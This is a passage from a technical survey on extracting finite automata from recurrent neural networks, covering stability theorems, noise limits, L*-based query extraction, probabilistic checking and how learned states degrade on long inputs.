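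The result on grids follows from similar reasoning. Let p and q be different states of the smallest DFA, and suppose a hidden state in R(p) were extremely close to one in R(q). After the next symbol, the two would be less than 2ε apart, and noise could then push both onto the same point. From there the network would treat them identically, although some continuation requires different verdicts. If p and q themselves have different verdicts, the closed regions keep R(p) and R(q) apart, because two closed regions that do not overlap inside a bounded cube always have a gap between them. In both cases, R(p) and R(q) must be at least some fixed distance apart, so if the grid's cells are smaller than that distance, no cell can contain hidden states from both.

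The original parity network, for example, starts at 0.60. If each step can add or subtract up to 0.04, the "even" values never fall below 0.60 and the "odd" values never rise above 0.395, even when every disturbance pushes towards 0.5. The gap is just over 0.2, so any grid with five or more divisions keeps the two apart. A coarser grid may or may not. With q = 2, the single cut falls at 0.5 and extraction succeeds, but with q = 3, the middle cell runs from 0.33 to 0.67 and contains both the "even" value 0.60 and the "odd" value 0.35.

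Casey's theorem also gives a way to show that a network is fragile. Attractors for different states must lie in different classes, so each symbol needs at least as many separate attractors as it has loops. Parity has two loops on b, but the halved network has only one attractor for b, at 0.5, so any noise, however small, prevents it from recognising parity. Rounding in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic already introduces some noise. After about 120 symbols, the network's distance from 0.5 shrinks to the size of the rounding error, and whether it still answers correctly depends on how the computer rounds.

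This answers a large part of *Fool's Gold*. Kolen showed that quantization can fail at every resolution, but Casey's conditions rule this out. Chaos is still possible because the attractor for a loop need not be a single point, though the whole attractor must stay inside one class. The theorem does not specify how fine the grid must be. That depends on how much noise the network can withstand and how strongly it stretches the gaps between nearby states, and an analyst usually knows neither in advance. If a ten-unit network needed cells 0.05 wide, the grid would have about ten trillion of them, and an analyst who stopped at a coarser grid could not tell from the theorem that it was too coarse.

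More recently, Ginn and colleagues cited this result as a reason to expect clusters of hidden states to correspond to automaton states. The theorem covers only networks that have robustly learned a regular language, whereas theirs learn from real, noisy lists of words and spellings. It therefore makes their method plausible, but evidence that the method works has to come from the extracted machines' accuracy on held-out words.

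### Building stable states by hand

Casey's theorem describes the properties a robust network must have but does not show that such a network exists for every automaton. Omlin and Giles filled this gap with a method for converting any DFA into a second-order network. A DFA with n states becomes a network with n + 1 units, one for each state and one to indicate whether the input is accepted. At any moment, the unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state units close to 0.

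All the weights depend on a single number H, the rule strength. For each transition that takes state j to state i on symbol k, the recipe sets at most three of them:

- The weight from unit j to unit i on symbol k is +H, which switches the new state on.
- The weight from unit j to itself on symbol k is −H, which switches the old state off. If the transition is a loop, this weight is +H instead.
- The weight from unit j to the verdict unit on symbol k is +H if state i accepts and −H if it rejects.

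Every unit also has a constant −H/2 added to its sum, and all other weights are zero. For parity with H = 6, the two state units take these values on the string aaba:

| String read so far | "Even" unit | "Odd" unit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| aa | 0.938 | 0.000 |
| aab | 0.933 | 0.047 |
| aaba | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The high value moves to the correct unit each time, but it gets a little lower. It may level off, or it may keep falling until it no longer distinguishes the network's current state from the others.

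If a unit receives a total signal x from the other units, before multiplication by H, its next value is

h(x, H) = 1/(1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2))

which is the same as σ(Hx − H/2). Ignoring the small values of the other units, each symbol applies this function once to the high value, so its fate depends on what happens when h is repeated. The reader has met two cases already. With H = 6 it is the original parity network's update on b, and with H = 3 it is the halved one.

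For every H, h(0.5, H) = 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point. The slope of h is steepest there, at H/4. If H is below 4, every step brings any two values closer together, and all starting values converge to 0.5. At H = 4 they still converge, but much more slowly. In both cases the network gradually loses information about its state, whatever the automaton. If H is above 4, the slope at 0.5 exceeds 1, so 0.5 repels nearby values. Two new fixed points appear, one below 0.5 and one above, and each attracts all values on its side of 0.5. In an earlier version of the paper, Omlin and Giles noted that these two points always add up to 1.

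Solving h(x, H) = x gives the following values for a single unit. The last column shows the largest disturbance that could push a high value towards 0.5 at every step without moving it past 0.5.

| H | Stable fixed points | Effect of one step on a small error | Lasting disturbance tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 only | shrinks to 75% | none |
| 4 | 0.5 only | hardly changes | none |
| 5 | 0.145 and 0.855 | shrinks to 62% | 0.031 |
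| 6 | 0.071 and 0.929 | shrinks to 39% | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.021 and 0.979 | shrinks to 17% | 0.133 |

Errors also shrink at H = 3, but so does the difference between the two states, because the network no longer pushes apart values near 0.5.

### How large the weights must be

In a real network the units for the inactive states are not exactly zero, and their small values add up. Suppose ten states lead to state i on the same symbol, the network is in none of them, and H is 6. If each of the ten units sits at 0.047, they send unit i a total signal of 0.47. Its next value is about 0.45, although it should be close to zero. The more transitions lead into one state on one symbol, the larger H has to be.

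To test the recipe, Omlin and Giles generated a random DFA with 100 states over the symbols 0 and 1 and built the corresponding network of 101 units. They raised H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and ran 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 at each setting. The network misclassified many strings when H was small. Its performance improved sharply as H rose from 5 to 6, and it made no errors above 6.3.

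They also derived values of H that guarantee correct classification at every length. The earlier version of the paper gives 10.4 for this DFA. The revised version of February 1996 drops that figure and sets stricter conditions. The earlier calculation ignored the signals an inactive unit receives from other inactive units, while the revised one allows for them to raise the unit's resting value. In the worst case, where every unit receives signals from all n others, the revised conditions require H to exceed a threshold that works out at about 16.9 for n = 100.

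Few automata come close to that case. Omlin and Giles therefore proved a second version in which D, the largest number of transitions into any one state on any one symbol, replaces n in the fixed-point calculation. For D = 4, the same threshold is about 9.1. Both figures are well above the 6.3 that was enough in the experiment. Omlin and Giles say their conditions are generally much too strict, because typical automata lack the worst-case properties that the conditions assume. They report that an H of about 6 was enough for random DFAs of any size, and they expect H to grow with the size of the automaton only when many transitions lead into the same state.

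The construction also tolerates imprecise weights. Omlin and Giles considered networks in which the weights that the recipe leaves at zero instead take random values between −W and W. The states remain stable if W is below a limit, which rises with H and falls as the network gets larger.

For every DFA, there is a sigmoid network that holds the discrete states over inputs of any length, so Kolen's objection cannot be that such networks are unable to do this. But Omlin and Giles chose the weights themselves. They describe the result as "only a proof of existence" and do not claim that training can find such a solution. Training adjusts the weights until the errors on the training strings are small, and for short strings that can happen long before the network has the fixed points it would need for long ones.

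### Noise with and without a limit

Casey's theorem and the recipe of Omlin and Giles both start from a regular language, whereas Maass and Orponen start from noise. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, they proved that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce a very broad class of continuous systems, including recurrent networks, to the power of finite automata. Any language that such a noisy network recognises reliably is therefore regular, even if nobody trained the network on a regular language.

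Noise has this effect because, if two hidden states are close enough, the noise after the next symbol makes it nearly impossible to tell which of them the network came from, and later inputs cannot recover the difference. A bounded space has room for only finitely many states that are far enough apart to stay distinguishable. A noisy network with a fixed accepting region can therefore reliably recognise only regular languages, so it cannot reliably recognise rⁿlⁿ at every length. Kolen and Pollack had argued that a physical system's place in Chomsky's hierarchy depends on the observer, but the place of such a network does not.

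Conversely, Maass and Orponen proved that networks can recognise every regular language if the noise never exceeds a sufficiently small limit. This is consistent with the fixed points above, where a high value at H = 6 stays high under any disturbance below about 0.069.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so very large disturbances are extremely rare but always possible, and this restricts the languages that a network can recognise at every string length. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, add an independent Gaussian disturbance to the sum inside each unit at every step. Because the network's answers are then random, they count a language as recognised if the network accepts every string in it with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ, for some fixed margin ρ. They prove that such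 a network can recognise only definite languages, in which membership of every sufficiently long string depends on a fixed number of its last symbols. For example, it can recognise the strings that end with 0, but not the strings that begin with 0.

The proof relies on a condition due to the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin. Because the noise can carry the network almost anywhere, at every step there is some probability c, the same for all hidden states, that the next state is drawn from one common distribution. When that happens, the next state does not depend on anything the network read before. The probability that this has not happened after r steps is at most (1 − c)^r. Once this bound is smaller than 2ρ, the network cannot accept one string and reject another if both end in the same r symbols, however they began.

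Parity is not a definite language, because adding one a to the start of a string changes whether it belongs to the language, however long the string is. None of the seven Tomita grammars is definite either. Each contains arbitrarily long strings that stop belonging to the language when a few suitable symbols are added at the front, such as a 0 before a long run of 1s in number 1. So under Gaussian noise no recurrent network of this kind can recognise any of the field's standard test languages at every length. This holds whatever the network's size and weights, whatever the parameters of the noise, and however large H is.

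The theorem's practical effect is much milder than it sounds, because the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length. Suppose noise flips a parity network between "even" and "odd" with probability p at each symbol. After t symbols, the network gives the right answer with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)^t)/2. If p is one in a million, it is still right three times out of four after about 347,000 symbols. Larger weights make such flips rarer and delay the failure. Casey's assumption is more appropriate for a network run as software, where rounding errors are bounded. Maass and Sontag were writing about analog units in electronic or biological hardware.

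For definite languages, they do give a construction that achieves any desired reliability. It stores the last few symbols in a chain of units and passes each symbol to the next unit at every step, so the network never has to hold a state. Multiplying all the weights by a large factor then protects each unit against the noise.

### What a test on finitely many strings can show

The results of Tiňo and colleagues and of Casey assume that the network answers correctly on every string, however long, which no test of a trained network can establish. The halved parity network would pass any test with strings of up to a hundred symbols, although it lacks the attractors that a robust network must have according to Casey's theorem.

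Trained networks can also lack some stable states. Tiňo and colleagues describe one that reproduced its training set perfectly. Its automaton had a loop on the symbol a in each of its four states, but the network had attractors for only two of those loops. They also point out that an analyst can extract a correct automaton from a network that does poorly on long strings, as long as the sample strings are short and the grid separates the regions the network passes through early on. A correct automaton is therefore not evidence that the network has stable states, which can be inferred only from reliable answers on strings of every length.

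## The view that an automaton should be judged by its answers

An analyst can treat the extracted automaton purely as a model of the network's answers, without settling whether the network has stable states. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) distinguishes explaining why an input leads to a particular output from characterising the network's internal structure, and attempts only the first. On this view, an automaton is good if it accepts and rejects the same strings as the network. Its states need not correspond to clusters or anything else identifiable in the hidden space.

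The theorem of Tiňo and colleagues gives this view some support, because it identifies the network's states from its outputs alone. An analyst who compares outputs directly does not need the assumption that Kolen criticized. But there are infinitely many strings, so the analyst needs a good way to choose which to test.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin published the best-known method, an algorithm called L*, in 1987. It learns a regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question: whether a given string is in the language (a membership query), and whether a proposed DFA recognises exactly that language (an equivalence query). If the DFA does not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

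L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a string read so far, each column for a possible continuation, and each cell records whether the combined string is in the language. Two strings with different rows cannot lead to the same state, because at least one continuation produces different answers for them. L* treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state until a continuation added later distinguishes them.

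Mayr works through the language of repetitions of ab, which is Tomita grammar 2 in different letters. The empty string belongs to it, but a and b do not. L* therefore creates a second state for a, then queries aa and ab, of which only ab belongs. So far b and aa have the same row as a, so L* assigns them to the same state. The resulting two-state DFA moves from the accepting start state to the rejecting state on either symbol, stays there on a, and returns to the start state on b. It wrongly accepts bb, which the teacher gives as a counterexample.

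L* adds b and bb to the table. The rows for a and b are still identical, but adding another b to each gives different answers, since ab belongs to the language and bb does not. L* therefore adds a column for that continuation:

| String read so far | In the language? | In the language after one more b? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | no |
| a | no | yes |
| b | no | no |
| bb | no | no |
| aa | no | no |
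| ab | yes | no |

The table now has three different rows, so the next DFA has three states: the start state, the state after a, and a state from which no continuation leads to acceptance. This DFA is correct, and the algorithm stops.

Every DFA that L* proposes is the smallest one consistent with the answers so far. If the language is regular, L* always ends with the smallest DFA for that language. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

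### The network as teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained RNN as the teacher. The network can answer a membership query by processing the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, because the network has no finite list of states to compare with the proposed DFA. Weiss and colleagues therefore return to dividing the hidden space, but use the regions only to search for counterexamples.

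The search begins with the whole hidden space as a single region. It runs the network and the proposed DFA side by side from their starting states, tries every symbol, and pairs each region with the DFA state reached at the same step. If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, which L* uses to revise the DFA.

The search can also reach a region that it has already paired with a different DFA state. Because the DFA has no redundant states, some continuation is accepted from one of the two states and rejected from the other. The search appends this continuation to the two strings that led to the region and runs the network on both. If the network's output differs from the DFA's on either string, the search has found a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the network treats the two hidden states differently, so the region is too coarse.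 A small classifier then separates the new hidden state from the earlier ones, which adds one region, and the search starts again.

For example, with the one-unit parity network, L* needs five answers, for the empty string, a, b, aa and ab, to propose the correct two-state DFA. The search pairs its single region with "even" at the starting value of 0.60. After an a, the value is 0.35, still in the same region, but the DFA is now in "odd". The network accepts the empty string and rejects a, just as the DFA does, so the region has to be split. With a boundary halfway between the two values, near 0.48, the search finds no more conflicts. The network's behaviour changes at 0.5, but the misplaced boundary causes no errors because the network never reaches a value between 0.48 and 0.5.

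With grid extraction, a poor choice of regions can produce unnecessary states. Weiss and colleagues instead build the DFA with L*, which adds a state only when the network has given different answers to actual strings. Their search for differences between the DFA and the network continues only from the first hidden state it finds in each region, so it also relies on nearby states behaving alike and can miss a difference. They acknowledge that a DFA can pass this search without being equivalent to the network.

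Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed how easily this can happen in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*. They normally make the first split along ten dimensions, which creates about a thousand regions, and usually test a DFA on 100 random strings before accepting it. When they removed both precautions, the search accepted most of L*'s first guesses. In one set of networks, which used gated recurrent units (GRUs, a design similar to the LSTM) with 100 units per layer, the target languages needed ten states. The DFAs extracted from these networks had 1.7 states on average and agreed with the networks on only about 55% of strings.

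### Results on regular languages

With these precautions, the method worked very well on small languages. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on each of the seven Tomita grammars and recovered the correct DFA from each network in under a second. They then generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and trained six networks on each. Where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted DFAs agreed with them on every sampled string, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

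They ran two older methods on the same networks. These are the averages for the largest networks, with 500 units per layer, on ten-state languages over three symbols:

| Network | Method | Seconds | States | Agreement at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | L* | 16 | 10 | 100% |
| LSTM | k-means | 251 | 12 | 89% |
| LSTM | grid, q = 2 | 503 | 64,720 | no strings covered |
| GRU | L* | 12 | 10 | 100% |
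| GRU | k-means | 93 | 10 | 98% |
| GRU | grid, q = 2 | 502 | 82,378 | no strings covered |

The grid method reached its time limit of 500 seconds. Its unfinished DFAs were missing so many transitions that they could not process any sampled string of 50 or more symbols. Clustering did much better, and on GRUs trained on five-state languages it was about as good as L*. Weiss and colleagues could not explain why clustering did worse on LSTMs. The table gives averages over ten networks, and other researchers have measured how much the results of L* vary.

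### Networks that only seemed perfect

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within a few seconds, however, their search found that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

They also trained a GRU on strings of letters with balanced parentheses, again to perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. L* produced DFAs that handled increasingly deep nesting, until the search returned a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. Another GRU, trained on three kinds of bracket, accepted a string whose brackets closed in the wrong order. By then L* had built a sensible DFA with 26 states, and the next one had 47.

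These errors differ from those Kolen's argument predicts. The string 25.net has only six symbols, which leaves little time for small differences to grow. The network had learned the wrong rule, and its test set happened not to include the strings that would have shown this. Weiss and colleagues compare the network with a system that Gorman and Sproat trained on 22 million examples. That system made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made a few on a later test.

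L* has to reproduce every mistake it finds in the network, so the DFA can become very large. After 178 seconds with the email network, the DFA had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The next revision did not finish in the time allowed. A short list of misclassified strings was more useful here than the automaton, and an analyst who only wanted to know whether the network was reliable could have stopped after the first misclassified string.

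The bracket network also raises the observers' paradox again. It was a language model, so it gave probabilities for the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting strings. Weiss and colleagues turned it into a classifier by accepting a string only if the network gave each symbol, and the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.01. A different threshold gives a different language, so in this case the analyst does help decide what the network recognises.

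### Sampling at random

The search for counterexamples needs access to the hidden states, which a company may be unwilling to reveal. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) proposed a probabilistic alternative that produces an approximately correct DFA. It answers equivalence queries by comparing the network's classifications of random strings with the DFA's. If they all match, the analyst accepts the DFA, whose error rate is probably below a known bound.

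If the network and the DFA disagree on more than 1% of the strings in the distribution the analyst samples from, the chance that 300 random strings reveal no disagreement is below 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A single test of 300 strings that finds no disagreement therefore gives 95% confidence that the disagreement is at most 1%.

L* may need several equivalence tests, and each one is another chance for a bad DFA to pass. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, allow for this by using a larger sample in the i-th test:

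m = (i/ε) ln(2/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error and 1 − δ is the required confidence. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 100 × ln 40 = 368.9 strings, or 369 after rounding up. A first DFA with an error above 0.01 then passes less than 2.5% of the time, which leaves the rest of the 5% allowed by δ for mistakes in later tests. The larger sample sizes that Mayr and colleagues report for one experiment fit a different formula, (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε, but both formulas give the same number for the first test.

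L* may never finish if the network's language is not regular, so Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states and the length of the queries. If the algorithm reaches a limit, the last DFA may still disagree with the network on k of the m sampled strings. The error bound is then

ln(C(m, k)/δ)/(m − k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of m. With 369 strings and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.8% if there are no disagreements, 2.4% if there is one and 7.6% if there are five.

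These guarantees apply only to the distribution the analyst samples. Watrous and Kuhn's network for Tomita grammar 1 was right on every string of up to 15 symbols but rejected a string of a hundred 1s. If the analyst samples only strings of up to 15 symbols, the network will always agree with the correct DFA, and a larger sample will not help. Adding a few long strings may not help much either, because if they make up only 0.5% of the distribution, the network and the DFA can disagree on all of them and still be within the 1% limit.

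Short strings can also be too rare to appear in the sample. In the parentheses experiment, which used an alphabet of 28 symbols, the string (()) is one of 614,656 possible four-symbol strings. Weiss and colleagues gave random sampling 400 seconds on each of two networks trained on this language. The resulting DFAs handled nesting to depths of two and three, while the search based on hidden states reached a depth of eight on both. On easier languages, random sampling worked well, recovering all seven Tomita grammars in about ten seconds each.

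Mayr and colleagues respond that Weiss and colleagues' search does not measure how closely the DFA matches the network. Sampling does provide a measure, but it means little if the network will later face a different kind of input from the one sampled.

They also found a way to check a network without extracting its whole language. The analyst specifies a property, and L* learns the set of strings that the network accepts even though they violate it. If the learned set is not empty, the algorithm has found a string on which the network violates the property. If the set is empty and passes the final test, violations are probably rare in the sampled distribution. This avoids a problem with checking an extracted DFA, where an apparent violation may be an error in the DFA and not in the network.

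### Fidelity and accuracy can pull apart

Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 long strings correctly and a DFA classifies all 1,000 correctly. The two agree only on the 600 strings that the network gets right, so the DFA has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 60%. Another DFA that gave the same answers as the network on every string would have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

Only the second is suitable for checking the network, because the first would hide 400 errors. An extracted DFA that outperforms its network, as researchers report in some cases, is not faithful to that network.

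High fidelity can also be less impressive than it looks. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, the LSTMs with 50 units per layer had an average accuracy of 91% on the ten-state languages. The correct ten-state DFA would therefore have agreed with them on about 91% of the test strings. The DFAs that L* extracted had 68 states on average and agreed with the networks on 89% of the training strings. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of strings, but the extra states do not seem to have made the extracted DFAs more faithful to the networks than the correct DFA.

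L* did better on a group of LSTMs that had learned their languages poorly. These networks were right on only 74% of the test strings, but after 1,000 seconds L* had produced DFAs that agreed with them on about 90% of the training strings, so the DFAs must have captured many of the networks' mistakes. The DFAs had 810 states on average, though, which would make them hard for a person to read.

### Why there is no general test of equivalence

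An algorithm can compare two DFAs by running them side by side and checking every pair of states that they reach together. Machines with n and m states have at most n × m such pairs. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that this takes polynomial time for DFAs, whereas the same problem for nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method that always works for nondeterministic automata, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

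The problem can be even harder for a network. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied networks that give each string a weight instead of a verdict. The hidden units use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network gives the same weights as a probabilistic automaton.

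A recurrent network can simulate any computer program, running one step for each symbol it reads. It can also be designed to give a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1) for as long as the program keeps running, and a different weight if the program ever halts. A one-state automaton can give every such string the weight 1/2^(n+1), so the network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether the two were equivalent could therefore tell whether any program halts, which is impossible. Even if the comparison covers only strings up to a given length, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

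The proof for unlimited length stores the program's memory in the digits of the hidden values, which requires unlimited precision. Real networks have limited precision. One with 50 units of 32 bits each has at most 2^1,600 hidden states, so in principle it is a very large DFA and an exhaustive check would eventually finish, but nobody could run one in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that a related problem, finding how far the two sets of weights can differ on strings up to a given length, is NP-hard. They argue that this remains true for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision.

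The networks in most extraction experiments accept or reject strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open question whether an algorithm can compare a DFA with the set of strings whose weight reaches a chosen threshold. Another of their results seems to rule this out for their most general class of networks, because it implies that no algorithm can always tell whether that set is empty. Checking whether it is empty is the same as checking whether it matches a DFA that rejects every string.

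These are worst-case results, and some networks, such as the one-unit parity network, can be much easier to check. But because no practical method works for every network, researchers have to rely on searches and samples that can miss a difference.

### Inputs that are real numbers

L* tries every symbol from every state, so it cannot be used directly when the inputs are real numbers, such as sensor readings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata whose transitions are labelled with intervals instead of single symbols, so one transition might apply to any number from 0 to 10.

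Their method uses recorded runs of the network and does not query it further. The analyst first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes. The algorithm then arranges the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch as long as their inputs fall into the same classes. Each point in the tree stores the range of hidden states the network reached there. Finally, the algorithm merges points that have the same verdict and similar hidden states, measuring similarity by the angle between the centres of their ranges.

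Slimi and colleagues tested this on the Tomita grammars and on a new version in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. In their corrected results, the extracted automata had 100% fidelity on all fourteen languages. This is a fairly easy test of infinite alphabets, since only the sign of each number matters and the automata were the same size as for the original grammars. The method also merges states because their hidden vectors are similar, so it is open to Kolen's objection, unlike a purely behavioural method. Its fidelity score, like that of L*, still depends only on the answers.

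### What the answers leave unexplained

Critics can reply that an automaton with perfect fidelity still does not explain how the network produces its answers. The parity network and its fragile version with halved weights give the same answers to all short strings, so L* extracts the same two-state DFA from both. That DFA does not show that rounding errors could eventually make the second network track parity incorrectly.

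What happens to the network's hidden states may not matter to someone who only wants a description of its answers on the strings tested. Mayr distinguishes explaining outputs from characterising internal structure, and concedes that the automaton does only the first. But anyone who wants to know whether the network will keep giving those answers on longer inputs has to study the hidden states.

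## What happens to learned states on long inputs

Some networks lose their states on long inputs, even though an analyst can extract the right automaton from them. Zeng and colleagues found this in second-order networks trained in the ordinary way. Each network had four or five hidden units and learned either one of four small languages from Tomita's set or a toy vending machine, which accepts a sequence of coins once they add up to more than 30 cents. Each training set had 100 to 300 strings, with a maximum length between 10 and 20 symbols. The trained networks did well on new strings not much longer than that, but their accuracy dropped substantially on much longer ones.

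A network with four hidden units learned Tomita grammar 4, the set of binary strings that do not contain 000, from 100 strings of at most 15 symbols. During training, which succeeded after 52 passes through the data, its hidden states formed well-separated clusters. Zeng and colleagues then ran the network on strings of up to 50 symbols and plotted two of the hidden units against each other. The points stayed in their clusters on short strings, but as the strings grew longer, the points moved out along curved paths and collected between the clusters, where the network could not firmly accept or reject a string.

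The clusters merged like this in 14 of the 15 trained networks. The count excludes the vending machine because every long sequence of coins is worth more than 30 cents, so a network can accept them all without retaining any information about earlier coins. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, write that the network in essence "forgets" where its states are.

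Kolen had predicted a different failure, like the one in his three-unit network, where one tight ball of points spread over the whole attractor. In these networks, separate clusters merged, much as the "even" and "odd" values do in the parity network with halved weights. Zeng and colleagues described how the points moved but did not analyse the update that caused the movement. The best source for that analysis is Tiňo and colleagues' study of a smaller network.

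### A slow passage past a saddle point

Tiňo and colleagues trained a network with two state units on a machine with four states, A, B, C and D. The symbol b moves the machine from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, where it stays. The symbol a loops back to the same state, and the machine writes 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on that state. The training strings had at most five a's in a row. The network reproduced all the training strings, but it had attracting fixed points only for the loops in A and D.

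Tiňo and colleagues tracked the fixed points for the symbol *a* throughout training. At first there was one attracting point. From pass 59 there were two, and from pass 138 to pass 321 there were three. Then one of the three merged with a saddle point and both disappeared. A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others, and attracting points in such networks typically appear and disappear together with one. Further training therefore removed a stable state. The training strings never repeated *a* more than five times, so they did little to preserve it.

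Another saddle point remained between the attractors for A and D. A curve runs through it, made up of the points that repeated a's carry into the saddle. This curve separates the states that repeated a's carry to A's attractor from those they carry to D's. The network's versions of B and C lay very close to the curve, with B on D's side and C on A's side. From there, repeated a's first move the hidden state along the curve towards the saddle, where movement is slow, and only later away towards one of the attractors. The network can still give the right outputs in the meantime, because the output units change sharply across the curve. Most of the later training went into learning that sharp change.

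The imitation lasted for eight a's after b and ten a's after bb, both longer than any run in the training set. With more a's, B drifted to D and the output changed from 2 to 4. C drifted to A, so after bb and a long run of a's the network behaved as though it had read no b.

How long such an imitation lasts depends on how close to the curve it starts. Suppose the distance from the curve grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. The number of steps it takes to grow from d to r is then

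ln(r/d) / ln 1.2

If the network's distance from the curve grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, it takes ln 100 / ln 1.2, or about 25 steps, to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. Halving the starting distance to 0.0005 adds only ln 2 / ln 1.2, or about 4 steps. To stay within 0.1 of the curve for 1,000 steps, the network would have to start about 10^−80 from it. Ordinary 64-bit numbers near 0.5 are about 10^−16 apart, which limits the run to roughly 190 steps however well the network is trained.

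The growth in the trained network was faster than this. Tiňo and colleagues print the weights that it applied to a after 1,000 passes. Writing u and v for the two state units, each a replaces them as follows:

u → σ(8.61u − 3.96v)

v → σ(5.17v − 3.08u)

These weights put the saddle at about u = 0.406 and v = 0.978, and distances from the curve grow there by a factor of about 2.1 per step. The weights for b are not printed, so the starting points in this table are invented. Both have v = 0.9783, and they lie on opposite sides of the curve:

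| Number of a's read | u, starting from 0.4045 | u, starting from 0.4065 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4045 | 0.4065 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.386 | 0.425 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.324 | 0.494 | 0.170 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
| 9 | 0.068 | 0.950 | 0.882 |

Over the first four a's, both values move by less than 0.02, so they could easily be mistaken for two stable states. After nine a's, they are at opposite ends of the range. The gap between them grows exponentially, as in Kolen's argument, but only near the curve. Once the two points are close to their attractors, each attractor shrinks any further disturbance, so the network is not chaotic, but it reliably ends up in the wrong state.

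A network with three state units did better on the same machine. New attracting points formed during passes 53, 115 and 121, until each of the four loops had its own, and the network generalized correctly. In the two-unit network, each unit excited itself more strongly than the other inhibited it. Tiňo and colleagues prove that a network with such weights has no fixed point at which both units are below 0.5. The attracting points form near the corners of the square of possible states, so only three corners were available for four loops.

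### The state degradation diagram

Tiňo and colleagues also devised a way to detect such failures from the network's outputs, without locating any fixed points. They call the result a state degradation diagram. For the symbol a, the procedure is:

1. List the states of the target machine that have a loop on a, and find the shortest string leading to each.
2. Choose some short test strings to which the machine responds differently from each of these states. The test strings must not add further runs of a's in a looping state.
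3. For each listed state q and each number i from 1 up to a limit, such as 100, reset the network and feed it the string for q, then i a's, then a test string.
4. Compare the network's outputs on the test string with those the machine gives from q. If they differ from these but match the outputs from some other state p, draw an arrow from q to p.

A network that imitates the machine exactly has no arrows in its diagram. In the two-unit network, B decays into D and C into A. The diagram covers only repetitions of a single symbol, so a network could have no arrows for any symbol and still fail on a longer repeated pattern such as abab.

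A harder example came from a 1989 collection of circuit benchmarks. This machine has seven states, again with a loop on a in each. Tiňo and colleagues trained a network with six state units on 3,500 strings of 3 to 35 symbols. After 53 passes it did well on short test strings but poorly on long ones. The loops in states 4, 6 and 7 were stable, and the other four decayed:

| State | Longest run of a's it survived | What it decayed into |
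|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | state 2 |
| 5 | 8 | state 1 |
| 1 | 27 | a point that represents no state |
| 2 | 40 | the same point |

In the last two rows, the network ends at an attracting point that does not behave like any of the machine's seven states, even on short inputs. An analyst who sampled long runs of a's could therefore extract a state that the target machine does not have. Short tests can also miss instability, since a test that stopped at 30 repetitions would have found state 2 stable.

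### Correct automata from failing networks

Zeng and colleagues extracted machines equivalent to the correct minimal ones, although 14 of their 15 networks failed on long strings. Their extraction method helps explain the difference. They recorded hidden states on the training strings, which ended before the clusters began to merge, and computed each transition from the exact centre of a cluster, so no transition started with the error that builds up over a long string.

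An entry in the extracted table records a single step. In the two-unit network, for example, short strings show that an a leads from B back to B. The automaton can repeat that step forever, but the network can repeat it only about eight times. Extracting the right machine in this way shows that the network takes the right step from typical hidden states, but not that it can take a thousand such steps in a row.

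These automata are therefore not faithful to the networks on long inputs. A faithful automaton for the two-unit network would need a chain of states to count the a's after b, ending in D, and another to count the a's after bb, ending in A. It would still be finite, but it would be larger than the correct machine and would not perform the task correctly.

Zeng and colleagues responded by building a similar correction into the network itself, so that it rounds every hidden value to one of two levels at each step.

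### States that merge during training

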